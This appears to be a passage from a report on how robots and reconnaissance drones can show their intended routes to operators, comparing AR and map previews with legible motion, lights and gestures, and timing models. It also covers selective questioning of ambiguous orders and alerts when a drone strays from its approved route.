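The question of whether an arm will clip a block also suited a preview, because the answer depends on the exact path of every joint, and a bend that reveals the goal doesn't show that path. Similarly, an operator who wants to know whether the drone will pass over a village should look at a route on a map. Which crossing the drone has chosen is an easier question, and both methods should answer it more quickly.

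Rosen and colleagues first showed a robot arm's planned motion as an animation, but people had to watch it loop several times. The researchers switched to a still trail that shades from light to dark in the direction of travel. For a drone, a line on the map would similarly be much quicker to read than an animation of the planned flight.

### Pictures of the flight

Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, did the same for a flying robot, using a headset to overlay its intended motion on the scene for people working nearby. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum interview with Szafir, one of the researchers, describes the three designs they tested.

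The most detailed design drew lines from the drone to its next destinations, which appeared as spheres with shadows on the ground below. Timers above each sphere showed when the drone would arrive and leave. In another design, an arrow flew the route a few seconds ahead of the drone and left a line behind it. The last design covered the drone with a huge eye that looked towards its next stop. The most detailed design did best in both the task and participants' opinions. The eye gave a good idea of the drone's direction, but it reminded one participant of killer robots.

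The timers are an example of what a preview can add, because a drone's movement can hint at where it is going but not at how long it will stay there.

One rejected design put virtual walls around the drone's future path, which cluttered people's view. Another drew the path on the floor, which was clear but didn't show the drone's height. An ordinary map has the same problem, so an operator who has set a height limit needs to see the height as a number beside the line.

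Szafir adds that a separate screen forces people to look back and forth between it and the robot. In a related experiment, this made people crash a drone more often. An operator who sees the drone only as a symbol on a map doesn't have this problem, because the same map can show the planned path. Speech needs no screen, but it is hard to make out in noisy places and everyone nearby can hear it.

*Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) argues for previews mainly because legible motion isn't always available. In a cluttered or changing environment, a robot may have no room to exaggerate its motion. A drone that has to follow a narrow valley or stay in an approved corridor can't bend its path, but software can still draw its route.

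Previews no longer need special equipment. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports a study in which people became better at anticipating a robot's actions when a smartphone overlaid its goal, route and safety zone on their view. *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot to Communicate* found that people understood arrows and a simple map that a robot projected onto the floor, whether these showed its next move or where it was going in the longer term.

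### Lights, sounds and gestures

Movement sometimes communicates a robot's intention better than an explicit signal does. Pascher and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 ways that robots communicated an intention. In one of the studies, a robot dog that guides people with hearing loss got people to follow it more successfully by moving its head than by flashing a strip of lights. The researchers thought the head movements were easier to interpret. A flashing light has no natural meaning, so people have to learn one. In another study, people found arrows that a robot projected onto the floor easier to understand than flashing lights, probably because they already knew what an arrow means.

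The most relevant result in the review concerns a humanoid robot that took objects from the same set of bins as a person. It could show which bin it would reach for next by the way it moved, by a number on a display, or by both. Using both worked better than using either alone. Pascher and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because the display marks a definite moment when the intention changes, while the movement keeps providing information. (Small displays fixed to the bins did not significantly reduce the number of times the person and the robot got in each other's way, so a correct prediction doesn't always lead to a smoother response.)

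The review also describes the robot without the vibration in Che's experiment as using legible motion. This makes the result look like stronger evidence against legible motion than it is, because the planner was designed for other aims.

In 47 of the 77 papers, the person supervised the robot and stepped in if necessary, as an operator does. But nearly all the studies paired one person with one robot, and only two took place outdoors. Pascher and colleagues point out that flying robots usually need some way to communicate at a distance. They found little evidence on when a robot should first attract a person's attention, and how strongly, before showing where it will go. For an operator on a radio call, that could matter more than whether the robot shows its intent with a preview line or a bend in its path.

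### When the display and the movement disagree

A drone may change its route after launch while the map still shows the old one. The map then shows it going to one crossing while it flies toward the other.

Che and colleagues built a model of how people combine the two kinds of evidence. A signal multiplies the odds of the intention it names by:

A × exp(−t / M) + 1

Here t is the time since the signal, A sets its initial strength, and M sets how quickly people stop relying on it. In one simulated crossing, the robot signalled that it was going first, then slowed to give way. The modelled person believed the signal at first, then changed their mind as the robot slowed. Che and colleagues did not test this case on people.

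The model can also describe an operator who starts with no expectation either way. Suppose a voice announces "bridge" at launch, which makes the operator 95% sure of the bridge (A = 18), and M is two minutes. The drone flies straight to the ford. By the halfway point, the announcement has lost most of its influence, and the operator gives the ford a probability of 0.45. If the word "bridge" stays on the screen, its influence should not fade, and the probability is only 0.12. With no announcement, it would have been 0.73.

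A wrong display that stays up is worse than no display, because it gives the operator a reason to ignore what the drone is doing. A lasting display helps an operator who looked away, but it also keeps showing any error. The software should therefore base the preview line on the drone's current plan, show how old the information is, and remove the line if the connection drops.

Smaller mismatches can happen even when the plan is sound. Rosen and colleagues noticed that the virtual arm in the headset drifted several centimetres from the real one over a long session, which is enough to make a collision look like a near miss.

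### What each method costs in time

A preview delays every order by the time it takes to review, r. Legible motion delays every order by its detour, d. If the machine has misread the order, it also loses the time, L, that it takes to notice and correct the mistake. With a misreading in a fraction p of orders, the average cost is:

preview: r

legible motion: d + p × L

The operator has to restate a misread order either way, so that time cancels.

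L depends on whether the drone can change course in the air. The table assumes a 15-second review, a misreading in one order out of 20, the original ten-kilometre flight, and the gentle version of the bent path.

| | Extra time if the drone understood | Extra time if it misread the order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview before launch | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Bent path, operator redirects the drone halfway | 10 s | 38 s | 11 s |
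| Bent path, drone returns from halfway and starts again | 10 s | 532 s | 36 s |
| Straight path, operator redirects the drone when it reaches the ford | 0 s | 100 s | 5 s |

If the drone has to return, the preview is clearly better. Flying 261 seconds out and 261 seconds back takes so long that the preview is worthwhile if the drone misreads more than about one order in a hundred. A drone might have to return because it is carrying the wrong sensor for the bridge or doesn't have enough battery for the longer route.

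If the operator can redirect the drone while it is flying, the bent path is slightly quicker than the preview. But if average time is the only concern, the best option in the table is to fly straight without a preview and correct a mistake only after the drone reaches the wrong crossing. The bridge is only 100 seconds from the ford, so one such mistake in 20 flights adds an average of five seconds per flight.

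The 15-second review is also a guess, and the comparison between the preview and the bent path depends on it. If the operator can read the preview in less than 11 seconds, the preview is better than the bent path even when a redirect is possible. Rosen's participants took 12 seconds with the headset and 19 with the monitor, but they were looking for collisions among blocks. Seeing which of two crossings a line ends at should take a few seconds.

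Legible motion is a better substitute for a preview when the robot is an arm on a table. In the shared autonomy study, the legible reach took about 11.1 seconds, 1.2 seconds longer than the ordinary one. If the arm misreads one order in 20 and has to come back from halfway, legible motion adds an average of 1.2 + 0.05 × 11.1 seconds per order, or a little under two seconds. A five-second review would add more time than that unless the arm misread more than one order in three. A review as slow as those in Rosen's experiment would take longer than the reach itself.

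Time may be short because the drone has to leave quickly or because the operator has little attention to spare. With ten drones and a separate 15-second review for each, the operator spends two and a half minutes reading, and the last drone leaves that much later. Bending each flight path to make it legible adds only ten seconds per drone, and the delays overlap. But the operator still has to check every flight, and a single map with ten lines may well take less attention.

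### Mistakes that nobody notices in time

The time model assumes that the operator catches every mistake, but people let some wrong previews through and miss some wrong flights. Even the undistracted participants in the study by Wang and colleagues let between 3% and 11% of failures pass, and an operator with other work would probably do worse. By the earlier calculation, a confident operator also suspects a straight flight to the ford only about 16 seconds before the commit point, which leaves very little time for a radio call.

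Suppose that the operator overlooks one in 20 wrong previews and one in four wrong flights. Out of 100 orders, the drone misreads five. It then reaches the ford by mistake about 0.25 times with previews and about 1.25 times with legible motion, so previews prevent about one unwanted arrival per 100 orders. If the drone can change course in the air, previews also take 3.6 seconds longer per order than the bent path, or six minutes over the 100 orders.

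Previews are worthwhile for an operator who would accept six minutes of delay, spread over 100 flights, to keep one drone from appearing at the ford. They aren't worthwhile if the only consequence of going to the ford is a wasted trip of a minute or two. The two error rates are assumptions, and the answer depends on the gap between them. If the operator missed only one wrong flight in ten, previews would prevent one unwanted arrival per 400 orders, with 24 minutes of delay for each arrival prevented.

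No such calculation is needed for orders whose commit point is the launch or that set a condition for stopping. They need a preview because movement can't confirm them in time.

### Launching while the preview is on the screen

Most of these drawbacks come from making the drone wait for the operator. The software can instead launch the drone as it draws the route on the map, and let the operator review the route during the first part of the flight.

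The drone flies 300 metres during a 15-second review. If it is heading for the ford, turning towards the bridge at that point adds about a third of a second. If it has to return to the launch site, it loses 30 seconds, or an average of 1.5 seconds per order. An operator who takes a minute to reach the screen can still redirect the drone with a delay of a little over a second, and the line will still be readable. With the shorter launch distance of three kilometres, the commit point comes after about a minute, so a 15-second review leaves more than 40 seconds for a correction.

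The drone can fly straight because the line already shows its intent, so it doesn't need to bend its path to signal it. This suits an operator who would find a bend strange, and it gives a watching opponent fewer clues about where the drone is headed.

This arrangement looks best for ordinary reconnaissance flights with a working display, and the evidence on combined signals supports it, at least for nearby robots. It doesn't help when the launch itself can't be undone. It also depends on the operator eventually checking the screen, because a drone that has already taken off will carry out a misread order unless someone objects.

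### Asking only when it matters

If every order gets a preview, people also learn to press the button without reading. Systems can show previews only for orders that are ambiguous or that the operator couldn't undo. Che's planner was similarly selective with its vibration signals. It applied a fixed penalty to each signal, since too many would distract or annoy people, and in simulation it signalled only when it was unclear who should go first.

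Researchers at Brown University applied the idea to spoken requests. MIT Technology Review's *Seeing the mind of a robot in augmented reality* describes a robot that responded to a vague request for a bowl by asking "This one?" Asking adds fewer steps than fetching the wrong bowl. In a test with 16 volunteers, robots that could ask such questions finished about 25% faster and made fewer mistakes.

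Suppose the drone's software flags 20 orders out of 100 as ambiguous because the map shows two places that fit the words, and these include four of the five orders it would have misread. Holding only those 20 for a 15-second review adds an average of three seconds per order across all 100. The fifth misread order is among the 80 it doesn't flag. An operator who has learned that the software nearly always reads unflagged orders correctly would put the probability that the drone is heading for the ford at only about 0.03 halfway along a straight flight.

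Any system that asks selectively has this weakness. Software can detect that two crossings fit "the northern crossing", but if its map shows the ford and not the bridge, it won't ask. Sensible questions can also create false confidence. The Brown robot's questions led volunteers to think it understood phrases like "to the left of" when it didn't. After a few good questions from a drone, an operator could likewise assume it understands everything it doesn't ask about.

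Orders that nobody could undo should get a preview before launch even when the software's confidence is high, because that confidence might be wrong.

### Movement as a second check

The flight can still reveal mistakes that happened after the operator approved the route. The drone may have received an older version of the plan, or two drones may have swapped routes. The operator knows the intended path, so the flight should be predictable, and a bend that isn't on the approved line would look like a fault.

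Software can do most of this checking. It could alert the operator whenever a drone is more than 100 metres from its approved line. If a drone with an approved route to the bridge flew straight to the ford instead, the alert would go off after about 25 seconds. The operator wouldn't have to be watching or infer anything from the angle of the flight.

The alert can't catch a route that was already wrong when the operator approved it. If the operator approves a route to the ford out of habit, the drone will follow it exactly, and only a second look at the map before the commit point will show that it ends at the wrong crossing.
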